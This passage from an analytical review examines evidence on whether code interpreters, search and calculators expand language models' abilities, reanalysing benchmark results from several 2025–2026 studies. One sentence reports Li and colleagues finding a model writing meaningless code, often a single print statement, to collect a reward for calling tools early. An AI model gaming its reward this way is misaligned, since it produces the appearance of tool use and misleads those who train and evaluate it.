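| Lin and Xu's method | 70.6 / 87.6 | 63.9 / 78.0 | 66.1 / 81.9 |
| DART | 73.5 / 91.4 | 65.6 / 85.8 | 66.7 / 83.8 |

With a single attempt per problem, DART beats text-only training by 0.6 to 4.3 points. On a benchmark of 30 problems, 4 points is little more than one problem. For the smaller model, text-only training raised the AIME 2024 score by 17 points, about four times what DART added on top of that.

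Lin and Xu's method also beats text-only training at one attempt. But on AIME 2025 it falls behind at eight attempts, by 2 points for the larger model and 6 for the smaller one. So in this comparison, the tool doesn't reliably raise pass@k at every k.

Even DART's small lead doesn't come only from the interpreter, because its branching method also changes how the model learns. Li and colleagues tried two variations of DART on the smaller model, with the same interpreter each time. When they gave every part of a solution the same credit, the scores at one attempt were 70.6%, 61.7% and 64.3%, about level with text-only training. When they inserted the hints at random positions, the scores fell to 66.8%, 60.3% and 61.2%, below text-only training on all three benchmarks.

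On 36% of the problems at the start of DART's training, at least one attempt with code succeeded and every attempt in plain text failed. This share later rose to about 60%. But DART makes six attempts with a hint for every two without. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, with or without code, the same thing would happen on 47% of problems, so the 36% could arise even if code gave no benefit. Equal chances could not produce a share as high as 60% in this way, which suggests that code helped during training.

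These results don't rule out a large benefit from the interpreter. Li and colleagues used fewer training problems than Lin and Xu, and they scored 69.1% on AIME 2024 with Lin and Xu's method, compared with the original 78.3%. They also didn't test hundreds of attempts, so it is unclear how many of the 79 newly solved olympiad problems would still count as new in a comparison with equal training.

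### The same weights, with and without code

One can also avoid the problem of unequal training by testing the same model with and without a code interpreter. Bai and colleagues report both scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained on examples of tool use. Running code raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 27.3% to 40.2%. The gain was small on the easiest benchmark, from 75.0% to 78.8%, but the score on AIME 2024 more than tripled, from 8.1% to 25.8%.

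They then measured pass@k, with and without a prompt offering the interpreter, for the base version of that model and for a version they had trained by reinforcement learning to use code. At large k, the base model with the interpreter solved the most problems on all four test sets, more even than the model trained to use it. As in Yue and colleagues' text-only experiments, training did not extend the range of problems the model could solve, but here the interpreter did.

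These are the clearest signs in this group of experiments that running code can itself expand what a system solves, but they come from an older model that writes short solutions. Models that think at length already do much more of the calculation in text, which is probably one reason the gains in Li and colleagues' experiments are smaller. Running code can still make answers much shorter. Bai and colleagues' trained model averaged about 1,700 tokens per answer, compared with 13,800 for a text-only reasoning model of the same size, but it solved 34% of the problems, compared with 45% for the text-only model.

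### When the calculation gets deeper

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a puzzle that shows how a model performs as a single route to the answer gets longer. Mathematics benchmarks don't show this because they allow many routes to an answer. "OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the problems in the training data.

In the puzzle, a hidden rule assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each row of bits. The rule adds up a list of terms, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Each term has its own on/off switch in the row. It contributes 1 if its switch is on and three particular bits, out of twelve, are all 1. The model is given the first g terms and 32 labeled rows, and has to name the three bits of the next term. With 220 possible sets of three bits, a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

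For each row, the label y is

y = (a₁M₁ ⊕ a₂M₂ ⊕ … ⊕ a_gM_g) ⊕ M_(g+1)

Here ⊕ is the special addition, each a is a switch, and each M is 1 when that term's three bits are all 1. The solution takes three steps:

1. Work out the contribution of the known terms in every row.
2. Cancel it from the label, which leaves the value of the unknown term.
3. Take the rows where that value is 1. The three missing bits must be 1 in every one of them, and with enough rows no other bit will be.

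The method is the same at every depth, but the work grows with depth. About half the switches are on in a typical row, so 15 known terms require roughly 240 evaluations and 255 known terms require roughly 4,000. In this puzzle, unlike the random oracle, the prompt contains all the information the model needs.

Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both with high reasoning effort:

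| Known terms | Sol, text only | Sol, with code | Opus, text only | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's runs with code at 255 terms ended in server errors. Even if they count as failures, it solved 88%.

Without code, small Qwen3 models failed earlier and were near chance by 31 terms. With code, the small models trained to reason at length stayed accurate. Code also helped the versions without that training, but their accuracy still fell with depth, so the interpreter did not make up for every difference in the weights.

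Code could have helped for reasons other than execution. Writing a program might organize the model's thinking, or the extra turns might give it more chances to correct itself. To test this, Koplow and colleagues let two Qwen3 thinking models use code to solve a step with 31 known terms. They then left the successful program and its output in the context, switched off execution, and asked for the next term from new examples. Each model could revise its answer up to three times.

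Both models fell to chance. The one with 4 billion weights went from 0.2% to 0% over its revisions, and the one with 30 billion stayed at 0.4%. They had a working program but could not carry it out themselves, either internally or by writing out the steps. Koplow and colleagues did this control only with the small models, so it doesn't show what Sol or Opus would do with a program they couldn't run.

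Feedback from execution also helped. With 127 known terms, the larger Qwen3 model often needed only one program, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and fixing its code. At 31 terms, running code raised total token use by at most about 35%, and the larger models often used fewer tokens than when they calculated in text.

As supporters of the data view can argue, the models seem to have already learned the method and used the interpreter for bookkeeping, which fits how the puzzle works. But that bookkeeping took them from almost complete failure to almost complete success, so a measure of ability that ignores it leaves out most of what the system can do. Better weights can also increase the depth at which a text-only model fails, though every written step still uses tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, got nearly all of Mohsenvand's 1,000-digit sums right without tools, and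 each sum involves about a thousand digit additions with carries.

### What models use the interpreter for

The simplest use of code is to do a calculation. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, the model had to find the perimeter of a triangle within a larger figure. It chose coordinates and planned the solution in text, then wrote a program to compute the vectors, the angle bisector and the intersection points. The model could have worked through the steps the interpreter ran, but it would likely have made a mistake.

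Search changes the solution more. Another problem concerned polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of length b that fit inside a circle of radius a + b. It asked how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, allow such a polygon when a and b differ. The model turned this into an equation for x = a/(a + b):

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and returned 940. The insight was its own, but without the interpreter the model would have needed another way to finish.

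The program looked for solutions by checking whether the difference between the two sides changed sign across an interval. A sign change proves that a solution exists, but the program would miss two solutions in the same interval because the sign would be the same at both ends. The model answered directly from the output.

Models also use code to explore problems that no program can solve outright. Asked about the roots of a family of polynomials, Lin and Xu's model worked through one simple case and found √3 as a candidate answer. It then computed the roots for several other choices of coefficients, compared the results with √3, and moved on to an algebraic argument for why √3 was the limit. Experiments like this could explain how an interpreter helps with problems that look abstract.

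Models also commonly use code to check their work, but a check can be weaker than it looks. In an example from Li and colleagues, their model counts the ways nine players can choose among three ice cream flavors, with chocolate more popular than vanilla and vanilla more popular than strawberry. The model found three possible splits (6-2-1, 5-3-1 and 4-3-2) and a total of 2,016. It then ran a program that recalculated the same three splits and got 252 + 504 + 1,260 = 2,016. The model treated this as confirmation, but the program had checked only the arithmetic and would not have caught a missing split. A program that went through all 19,683 possible choices would have tested the reasoning too.

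Errors can be useful because they show that something is wrong. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a program failed because it used a list that the model had never defined. The model read the error message, added the missing code and got a result. Bai and colleagues found that 39% of their model's correct answers to AIME problems included at least one program that failed to run. Code that runs can still answer the wrong question, and in 36% of the incorrect answers, every program ran without errors.

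Running code more often doesn't necessarily improve results. Lin and Xu changed the training to reward earlier calls, and the model went from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per AIME problem. It made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. Accuracy stayed the same. Lin and Xu inspected many solutions and found no meaningless code written to earn the reward, but Li and colleagues reproduced the method and found such code, often a program with a single print statement.

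Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, looked for habits that distinguish models that use code well. They had another language model judge answers to symbolic reasoning tasks. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three models they tested, checked its results, set subgoals and worked backward from the goal in at least 96% of its answers. It abandoned a failing approach and tried another in 44% of its answers, compared with 9% and 7% for the two weaker models.

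A better model may show these habits more often, so Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also tried teaching the habits by adding them to the example solutions that models imitate before reinforcement learning with an interpreter. The average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 51.6% to 52.8% for its coding version. For Qwen3-8B, which already had the habits, the average fell from 74.0% to 65.6%.

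## What search adds to a model's knowledge

A search engine can give a model facts that it could not work out by reasoning, such as where a particular person was born, whereas a code interpreter mostly returns results that follow from what the model typed into it. Search is therefore the clearest example of a tool that makes a model "more connected", and it raises the question of whether a connection can itself be an ability.

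### How many facts fit into the weights

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares storing facts in a model's weights with looking them up. Each fact in the paper has a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany".

The limit on storage comes from counting. A model with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and each setting gives one set of answers. If the facts can be anything at all, every possible table of facts needs a setting of its own. For N people, and V_a possible values of attribute a, this means

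P ≥ (N / b) · Σ log₂ V_a

where the sum runs over the attributes. Twice as many people need twice as many weights.

In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, each invented person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. That makes about 2.5 billion combinations, so storing one person's facts takes about 31 bits. Storing the 4,000 facts about a thousand people takes about 31,200 bits. Language models in practice store around 2 bits per weight, according to earlier work that Houliston and colleagues cite, so a model would need at least 15,600 weights to store these facts.

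The bound applies to facts without any pattern. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family share a birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models could store the same number of facts. In the extreme case, a short rule replaces a whole table of facts, as one method of multiplication gives the product of every pair of numbers. The bound therefore matters most for the kind of knowledge that people keep in directories.

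### A model that only has to ask

With a database to query, the facts can stay outside the model. Houliston and colleagues prove this by describing a transformer of eight layers that can answer any question of this kind:

1. It recognizes the attribute from the wording of the question, so "Where was … born?" means birthplace.
2. It writes the start of the matching database query.
3. It copies the name from the question into the query, token by token.
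4. It copies the value that the database returns into its answer.

None of these steps requires knowledge of the person. The network has to recognize each type of question, so its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. The database still has to grow with the number of facts.

A proof that such a network exists doesn't show that training will find it. To test this, Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 weights, and looked for the smallest that could recall 95% of the facts. Without a database, the number of weights needed rose by about 8 per fact. The fitted line gives roughly 37,700 weights for 4,000 facts, more than twice the minimum calculated above. With a database, the number of weights needed leveled off after about 1,000 facts.

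Below that point, the models with a database still tended to memorize their training examples. On databases of new facts, they did worse than a program that gives the same answer to every question. With more varied examples, they learned to write queries that worked on databases they had never seen. This supports the data view's premise that models learn tool use from data, since the models trained on small sets had the same database access but did not learn the skill.

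### Can a connection be an ability?

In the first sense of "more capable", the database adds almost nothing. The model has learned how to query the database, but it can't supply the facts if someone disconnects it. In the second sense, the model gains access to everything in the database. The paper's title at the ICLR 2026 conference, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, describes the result fairly because it is about memory, not intelligence.

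Storing facts in an external database can also preserve a model's existing abilities. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned six existing models, with 135 million to 8 billion weights, on between 500 and 50,000 invented facts. Models that memorized the facts got worse at HellaSwag, an unrelated test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The smaller models declined most, but even the larger ones got worse beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query a database kept almost all of their earlier ability, and they learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps. The study added facts to models that were already trained, so it doesn't show that developers should leave facts out of the original training.

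A model can use facts stored in its weights without first realizing that it needs them, whereas a search needs a query. The experiment doesn't measure this advantage. However, a model may still be unable to use a stored fact in every way a task requires. Houliston and colleagues cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models could retrieve stored facts directly but had trouble comparing them or searching them in reverse.

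Real searching is also harder than copying a name into a fixed query, and results depend on both the model and the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests models on research questions that take repeated searches. GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching words, and 70.1% with a stronger search method. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) used the same benchmark with a better-configured BM25 and changed the model instead. GPT-5.2 answered 70.5% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 83.1%. The newer model may have searched better, read better or already known more of the answers. The stronger search method and the newer model each added about 13 or 14 points, so you can't tell from a score alone whether a system succeeded because of its search engine or its model.

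### Questions that need several searches

To answer "What is the nationality of the director of film X?", a model that knows neither the director nor the nationality has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. It can't write the second query until it has the first result. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts don't solve the problem, because no attempt can use another's results. Passing the name from one attempt to the next would make them a single attempt with two searches.

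*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure pass@k, which accounts for the number of attempts but not for how many rounds of search each attempt allows. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct when each allows up to T rounds of search. It uses the same formula as pass@k, applied to attempts that all have the same T.

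When T = 0, the model cannot search, and the measure is ordinary pass@k. Raising k shows whether more tries help, and raising T shows whether deeper interaction helps.

Zhai and colleagues applied the measure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, and to two further trained versions of it. One learned by imitating 200 worked examples of answering questions with search. The other learned by reinforcement on the same 200 questions, with a reward for each correct answer. The questions came from HotPotQA, where each question draws on two paragraphs. For each question, the search tool used BM25 to pick one paragraph at a time from a set of only ten, two of which were relevant.

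The table shows how many of 100 new questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. All 100 are "bridge" questions like the one about the director.

| Searches allowed | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Search made by far the largest difference. With the same weights, the base model solved 3 questions without search and 77 with it. The score of 3 probably understates what the model knew, because the imitation-trained model solved 20 without searching, and 200 training examples about other questions can't have taught it many of those answers. It may have learned to give a short guess where the base model gave no usable answer.

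The table also weakens the claim that these questions need two searches. One search was enough for 67 of them, and a second added only 9. The model may have known or guessed the missing half, or its one query may have retrieved the second paragraph directly, which is quite likely over 64 attempts with ten paragraphs to choose from. The argument about order is sound for facts that a model can neither recall nor guess, but few of these 100 questions seem to have depended on such facts.

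Zhai and colleagues also give a proof that allowing more rounds can never lower the score, but it has the same gap as Lin and Xu's, and their own data contradict the claim. On HotPotQA's comparison questions, which need two facts in either order, the base model's single-attempt accuracy fell from 31.6% with a limit of two searches to 18.6% with a limit of five. The higher limit evidently changed how the model behaved.

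### Did training extend what the model could answer?

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with a search tool extends the capability boundary, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found for text-only reasoning. On the bridge questions with up to five searches, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained model was slightly behind with one attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, but it moved ahead with more attempts, and its lead grew with their number. Learning to search made no difference on 100 mathematics problems without tools, where both models solved 84.

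The difference of four comes from five questions gained and one lost. If each of the six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The imitation-trained model gained three questions and lost seven against the base model, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 34% of the time. Neither result is good evidence that the boundary changed.

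The difference between the two training methods is clearer. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and the reverse happened once. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. However, this was one of several comparisons, and it rests on a single training run of each kind.

*WebSeer* (2025) provides some independent evidence that imitation is a weak training method. Training on examples made models of three sizes search more often, but accuracy on HotPotQA fell for those with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Only the 14-billion-parameter model improved consistently, so the harm that Zhai and colleagues found may be limited to smaller models.

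Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap between the methods to how the models learned, because both had the same training questions. But the training data still differed. The imitation-trained model trained on one constructed solution per question. The other made about 16,000 attempts of its own and trained for 55 hours, compared with 12 minutes. Imitation might also have worked better with more examples per question.

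To defend their counts, Zhai and colleagues ran a simulation that redraws 64 attempts per question from each model's observed success rate. In an average redraw, the reinforcement-trained model solves about 77 bridge questions instead of 81, because some of its successes were very rare. The simulation can't correct for questions that the base model could solve but missed in all 64 attempts, because it gives them a success rate of zero, which leaves them unsolved in every redraw.

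Such false failures are likely. A model that answers a question correctly once in 100 attempts on average has about an even chance of failing all 64. Both models' scores were also still climbing at 64 attempts, with the base model's rising from 67.5% at 16 attempts to 77% at 64. Zhai and colleagues define the boundary by unlimited attempts, but that definition, like the literal version of the leash theorem, rules nothing out for a real model.

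A base model's score at 64 attempts also doesn't limit what the model can do after training, because pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

### Better use of the same searches

According to Zhai and colleagues, training reweighted search strategies that the base model already had, favoring those that more often led to a correct answer. They don't claim that the trained model discovered new ones. Neither model gained much from searching more than twice. On the five newly solved questions, the base model usually found the right first paragraph but then repeated its question, wrote a query that missed the second paragraph, or picked out the wrong name. The trained model copied the name correctly and continued.

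To find out more generally what training had changed, Zhai and colleagues measured how well the base model could predict text from the trained model's successful attempts. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning. They take this as a sign that training had mainly changed how the model used what it found. But queries often repeat words from the question, which may make them easier to predict whichever model writes them. The imitation-trained model's queries also had lower perplexity than its reasoning, at 2.73 and 3.93. In another test, one model answered from paragraphs the other had retrieved. All four combinations of searching and answering models scored between 13% and 15%, too close together to distinguish the effect of better searching from that of better reading.

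In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) more cleanly separated getting close to a goal from completing the task. They used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, to compare two versions of a model, one trained by reinforcement and the other by imitation. One version started a task, and then each version tried to finish it from an identical copy of the situation. The reinforcement-trained version got within two actions of success about six times as often as the other, and it was also better at finishing from the same point. These gains may not hold outside games where software can verify the distance to the goal.

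As with the graph-coloring puzzles, making each step more reliable can produce what looks like a new ability. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time. It completes the whole task in about 0.6% of attempts, so 64 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time, even though it could already do every step some of the time before training.

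*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern with other tools. The study used PASS@(k,T) on programming, function calls, database queries and FrozenLake, a small grid game. Models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This is stronger evidence for the general claim of Zhai and colleagues than their own six questions. When only a few turns were allowed, the lead shrank and sometimes reversed.

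The typical step had not improved, however. When a trained Qwen3-4B and its base model were placed in the same situation, the trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of FrozenLake cases. After a deliberately inserted mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks after such a mistake, compared with 22.9% for the base model. It had mainly learned how to recover from mistakes, which helps only if the environment returns a result that reveals the mistake and the model has turns left to act on it.

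## When tools add nothing or make answers worse

A model that calls a tool and then answers correctly might have answered correctly without it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tool call that contributed nothing. A model had to name the material of a glove in a photograph of street food, and it wrote and ran a Python program before answering. The program only reloaded and displayed the photograph, without cropping or enlarging anything, so it gave the model no new information. Another model, without tools, gave the right answer on its first try.

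In 2025 and 2026, several groups gave models the same problems with and without tools. They found many cases where the tool made no difference and some where it turned right answers into wrong ones.

### Did the tools solve any new problems?

Guo and colleagues studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two systems that answer questions about images. Both write code to crop, enlarge or measure an image, or to do a calculation. The study's 15 benchmarks covered photographs, printed text, charts, and mathematics with diagrams.

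Guo and colleagues compared each system with two alternatives that had no tools. One was the same system with a prompt that forbade code. The other was a separate model that took images as input but reasoned only in text. They trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on part of DeepEyesV2's training data, after using another model to rewrite the worked solutions without the tool calls.

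Tools raised DeepEyesV2's scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others, as these five show (in percent):

| Benchmark | With tools | Same system, no tools | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 88.1 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| TreeBench (photographs) | 41.5 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 52.2 | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 28.4 | 28.5 | 29.3 |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 37.8 | 43.1 | 46.3 |

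Guo and colleagues also found that at least one of the two tool-free alternatives solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

DeepEyesV2 called a tool on practically every question, about 28,100 in all. Compared with its own tool-free run, the answers divide as follows:

| | Right without tools | Wrong without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right with tools | 52.3% | 9.3% |
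| Wrong with tools | 9.4% | 29.0% |

The tools came with about 2,600 corrections and about 2,600 new errors, so they left the overall score unchanged.

### What the overlap does and doesn't show

The 93.2% figure counts a success by either tool-free alternative, so the tool-free side had two chances at each problem. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 solved only about 85% of the problems it solved with them (52.3 out of 61.6). With tools, it also solved about 85% of the problems it solved without them, so each run solved some problems that the other missed.

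Some of these differences are probably luck. On MathVision, both tool-free alternatives missed 25.7% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, but all three systems scored between 28% and 30% overall. Each system made only one attempt, so the tool-free alternatives might have solved some of the missed problems on another try.

Thyme's 96.0% is even weaker evidence about tools, because Thyme called a tool on only 804 questions, less than 3% of the total. On nearly all of the roughly 16,900 problems it solved "with tools", it had tools available but didn't use them.

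Thyme scored 47.3% on MathVerse with tools available and 41.6% with code forbidden. The difference is more than 200 questions, but Thyme had called a tool on only 48, so most of the difference must have another cause. That cause is probably the change of prompt, since a prompt that forbids code can also make the model reason differently.

On the few mathematics questions where Thyme called a tool (123 across the six benchmarks), the calls seem to have helped. Thyme was right only with the tool on 27 of these questions and right only without it on 4, which is too uneven to be chance. DeepEyesV2, which called tools on every question, lost slightly more correct answers in mathematics than it gained by using tools. This comparison rests on few questions and two differently trained systems, but it suggests that choosing when to call a tool matters.

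Both systems are also small by current standards, and larger models may use tools better. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to the systems they studied. They think these systems were more reliable at learning how to call tools than at learning when a call would change the answer.

### Keeping only the call or only its result

Guo and colleagues also tested the program and its result separately, by editing finished transcripts and letting the model answer again. In one version they replaced only the result with an empty placeholder, and in the other they deleted only the program.

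On ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with the full tool exchange and 87.1% with the tool's result blanked out, so the result explains little of the model's five-point lead over the tool-free run. Writing the program may have helped by spelling out the reasoning, and the text before the call may already have contained the answer. When the program was deleted and the result kept, the score fell to 80.2%. A number is hard to use when the context doesn't explain where it came from.

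The tool's result mattered more on MathVerse, where blanking it out lowered the score from 52.2% to 48.0%. Guo and colleagues also used another model to classify what each call contributed. In mathematics, it classified 40.4% of DeepEyesV2's calls as supplying new and correct information that the system then used. In photographs, it classified 63.7% as failed or useless. Across all the benchmarks, the run without tools also solved 59.7% of the questions on which the call was classified as a real contribution.

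Tools could still be worthwhile if they let a model write less. In mathematics they often did. DeepEyesV2 averaged 904 tokens per MathVision question with tools and 1,626 without. But on V\* Bench, a test of fine detail in photographs, it averaged 354 tokens with tools and 56 without, and tools raised its score by less than two points.

The edited transcripts also show roughly how much answers vary by chance. Thyme called a tool on less than 1% of the mathematics questions, so there was almost nothing to edit. Yet when Guo and colleagues kept only the results, about 10% of its mathematics answers still switched between right and wrong, so the model's answers or the grading must vary between runs. DeepEyesV2's answers changed on 23% of the mathematics questions when it lost its tools. If it varies about as much as Thyme, nearly half of those changes may have had nothing to do with tools.

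### What the tool-calling format can cost

Tools can also lower accuracy, whatever they return, because the model must follow a set format, decide when to call a tool, write each call correctly and know when to stop. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this loss a "tool-use tax" and try to measure it in stages.

They used 500 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences added. Some of these sentences gave irrelevant background, for example, and others described a different person doing something similar. Each model worked under four conditions:

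1. It reasoned step by step in text, without tools.
2. It still had no tools, but had to answer in the style used for tool calls.
3. It could call a calculator, but the calculator returned only a useless placeholder.
4. It could call a working calculator.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all five versions.

| Model | Text reasoning | Tool-call style | Useless calculator | Working calculator |
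|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.44 | 84.84 | 30.64 | 52.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.40 | 78.56 | 50.92 | 75.76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72 | 86.76 | 48.84 | 76.60 |

For Qwen3-4B, the change of style costs 0.60 points, access to the useless calculator costs another 54.20, and making the calculator work gains back 21.44:

−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36

The model scores about 33 points lower with a working calculator than without one. The other two models lose 15.64 and 14.12 points.

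The total is a straightforward comparison, but the split is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 54.20-point loss to the protocol, but much of it may come from the missing results. They instruct the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and do none itself, so a model that obeys will fail if the calculator doesn't work. Making the calculator work then reverses a loss that the experiment caused. Adding the two steps together avoids this problem. Qwen3-4B loses 32.76 points when it goes from tool-call style without a tool to a working calculator.

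The tool prompt also changes more than access to a calculator. It calls for the final answer before a brief explanation, while the text-only prompt calls for working through the problem before giving the answer. The experiment therefore adds a calculator and reduces written reasoning at the same time, and the loss might be much smaller if the model could work through the problem first and also use the calculator.

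Two further tests suggest that the models used the calculator badly. In one, the calculator returned the correct final answer to the whole problem, yet GPT-4.1-mini got only 82.2% right, compared with 90.7% without any tool. The other test addressed answering too early. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B had averaged only 1.4 calls per problem, and more than half of its errors came with too few calculations to finish the solution. A small classifier was used to predict when a model was about to answer too early and make it continue. On held-out questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% when the model also had to review its work in words. It scored 82.6% on these questions without tools, so the two changes together recovered about three quarters of the loss without changing the model's weights.

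The three models scored lower with the calculator even on the original problems, before any distractions were added. They lost 39.8, 16.4 and 17.8 points, which is more than they lost on average over all versions. Distractions lowered the text-only scores a little. These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' presentation of the loss as something that happens when a problem contains distractions.

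To explain why the calculator's benefits didn't make up for its drawbacks, Zhang and colleagues looked at the problems that Qwen3-4B solved with the working calculator but not with the useless one. The model also solved 89.6% of these with text reasoning, so they infer that the calculator mostly duplicated what it could already do. But the model solved 85.4% of all the problems with text reasoning, so we'd expect a similarly high figure for almost any group of them. The high overall rate is enough of an explanation, because a model that already solves most of the problems has little to gain from a calculator.

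The loss was much smaller on HotPotQA questions, between 0.6 and 2.5 points, although the models used tools to search the supporting passages. The models without tools also had these passages, so the tools provided no extra facts.

These results are evidence that a badly used tool can make answers much worse, but they don't show how large the effect usually is. The task was school arithmetic, the only tool for it was a calculator, and the models were either small or from 2025. Running code often raised accuracy considerably on hard mathematics and long calculations, as described earlier.

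### Right answers with weaker reasoning

Running code can raise a model's score while making its solutions less convincing. If the task is to find the smallest value of an expression, a program can try many values and report the smallest one it finds, but this doesn't prove that no smaller value exists. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls it "tool-induced myopia" when a model relies on such results for a problem that requires a derivation.

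Researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model had judged Python useful but not sufficient. They used 1,000 of them to test seven models with and without a code interpreter. GPT-5 then compared pairs of solutions, one written with the interpreter and one without, and chose the one with fewer reasoning errors. It compared only solutions with correct final answers, so that differences in the result would not affect its choice.

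| Model | Correct without code, % | Correct with code, % | Judge preferred the solution without code, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues summarize this as gains of up to 19.3 percentage points in correct answers with tools, while tool-free reasoning wins up to 41.5% more often. The two figures come from different models. The 19.3-point gain is o4-mini's, and the judge had almost no preference between that model's reasoning with and without tools. The 41.5% figure is GPT-4.1-mini's. Its tool-free reasoning won 58.6% of comparisons, against 41.4% for its reasoning with tools, and its accuracy fell slightly with code.

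Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini gained the most correct answers, and they were the only models whose tool-free reasoning the judge didn't prefer. For Claude Opus 4, the judge clearly preferred the solutions written with code. For the other five models, accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 points, and the judge moderately preferred the reasoning without code. The table therefore doesn't support a simple trade-off between accuracy and reasoning quality.

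Other measures are consistent with the judge's verdicts. Solutions that used code omitted an average of 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, compared with 46.2% for solutions without code. With code, arithmetic mistakes were less common, but unsupported assumptions and gaps in the logic were more common. A model's solutions also tended to do worse in the comparison when it had made more code calls. Heavy use of code may weaken the reasoning, but harder problems probably also require more calls.

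Fatahi Bayat and colleagues checked the ten most suspicious solutions from each model by hand and found the problem in 54.3% of them. The rate among all solutions is presumably lower.

They also told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge then preferred its reasoning to that of the ordinary tool-using version in 52.7% of comparisons. But accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% the model scored without code. At least some of the correct answers seem to have depended on the shortcuts.

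A model that can run code is still able to derive results, but it does so less often. Whether this is a loss depends on the task. A numerical search that finds the right number is a good method when only the number matters, but it can't replace a derivation when someone needs a proof or needs to know whether the answer always holds.

### Right answers lost by a much larger model

Most of these losses could be a weakness of small or older models. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger and newer one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion weights. The test used 11,572 questions about images from six benchmarks, covering subjects such as science exams, geology and general knowledge. The model answered the questions three times without tools and three times with a search engine, a tool for opening web pages, and Python.

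Tools improved the average score on all six benchmarks and raised overall accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%. But on 9.7% of the 11,572 questions, or roughly 1,100, the model was right without tools and wrong with them. Since overall accuracy still rose by 2.3 points, the reverse must have been true for about 12% of the questions, or roughly 1,400.

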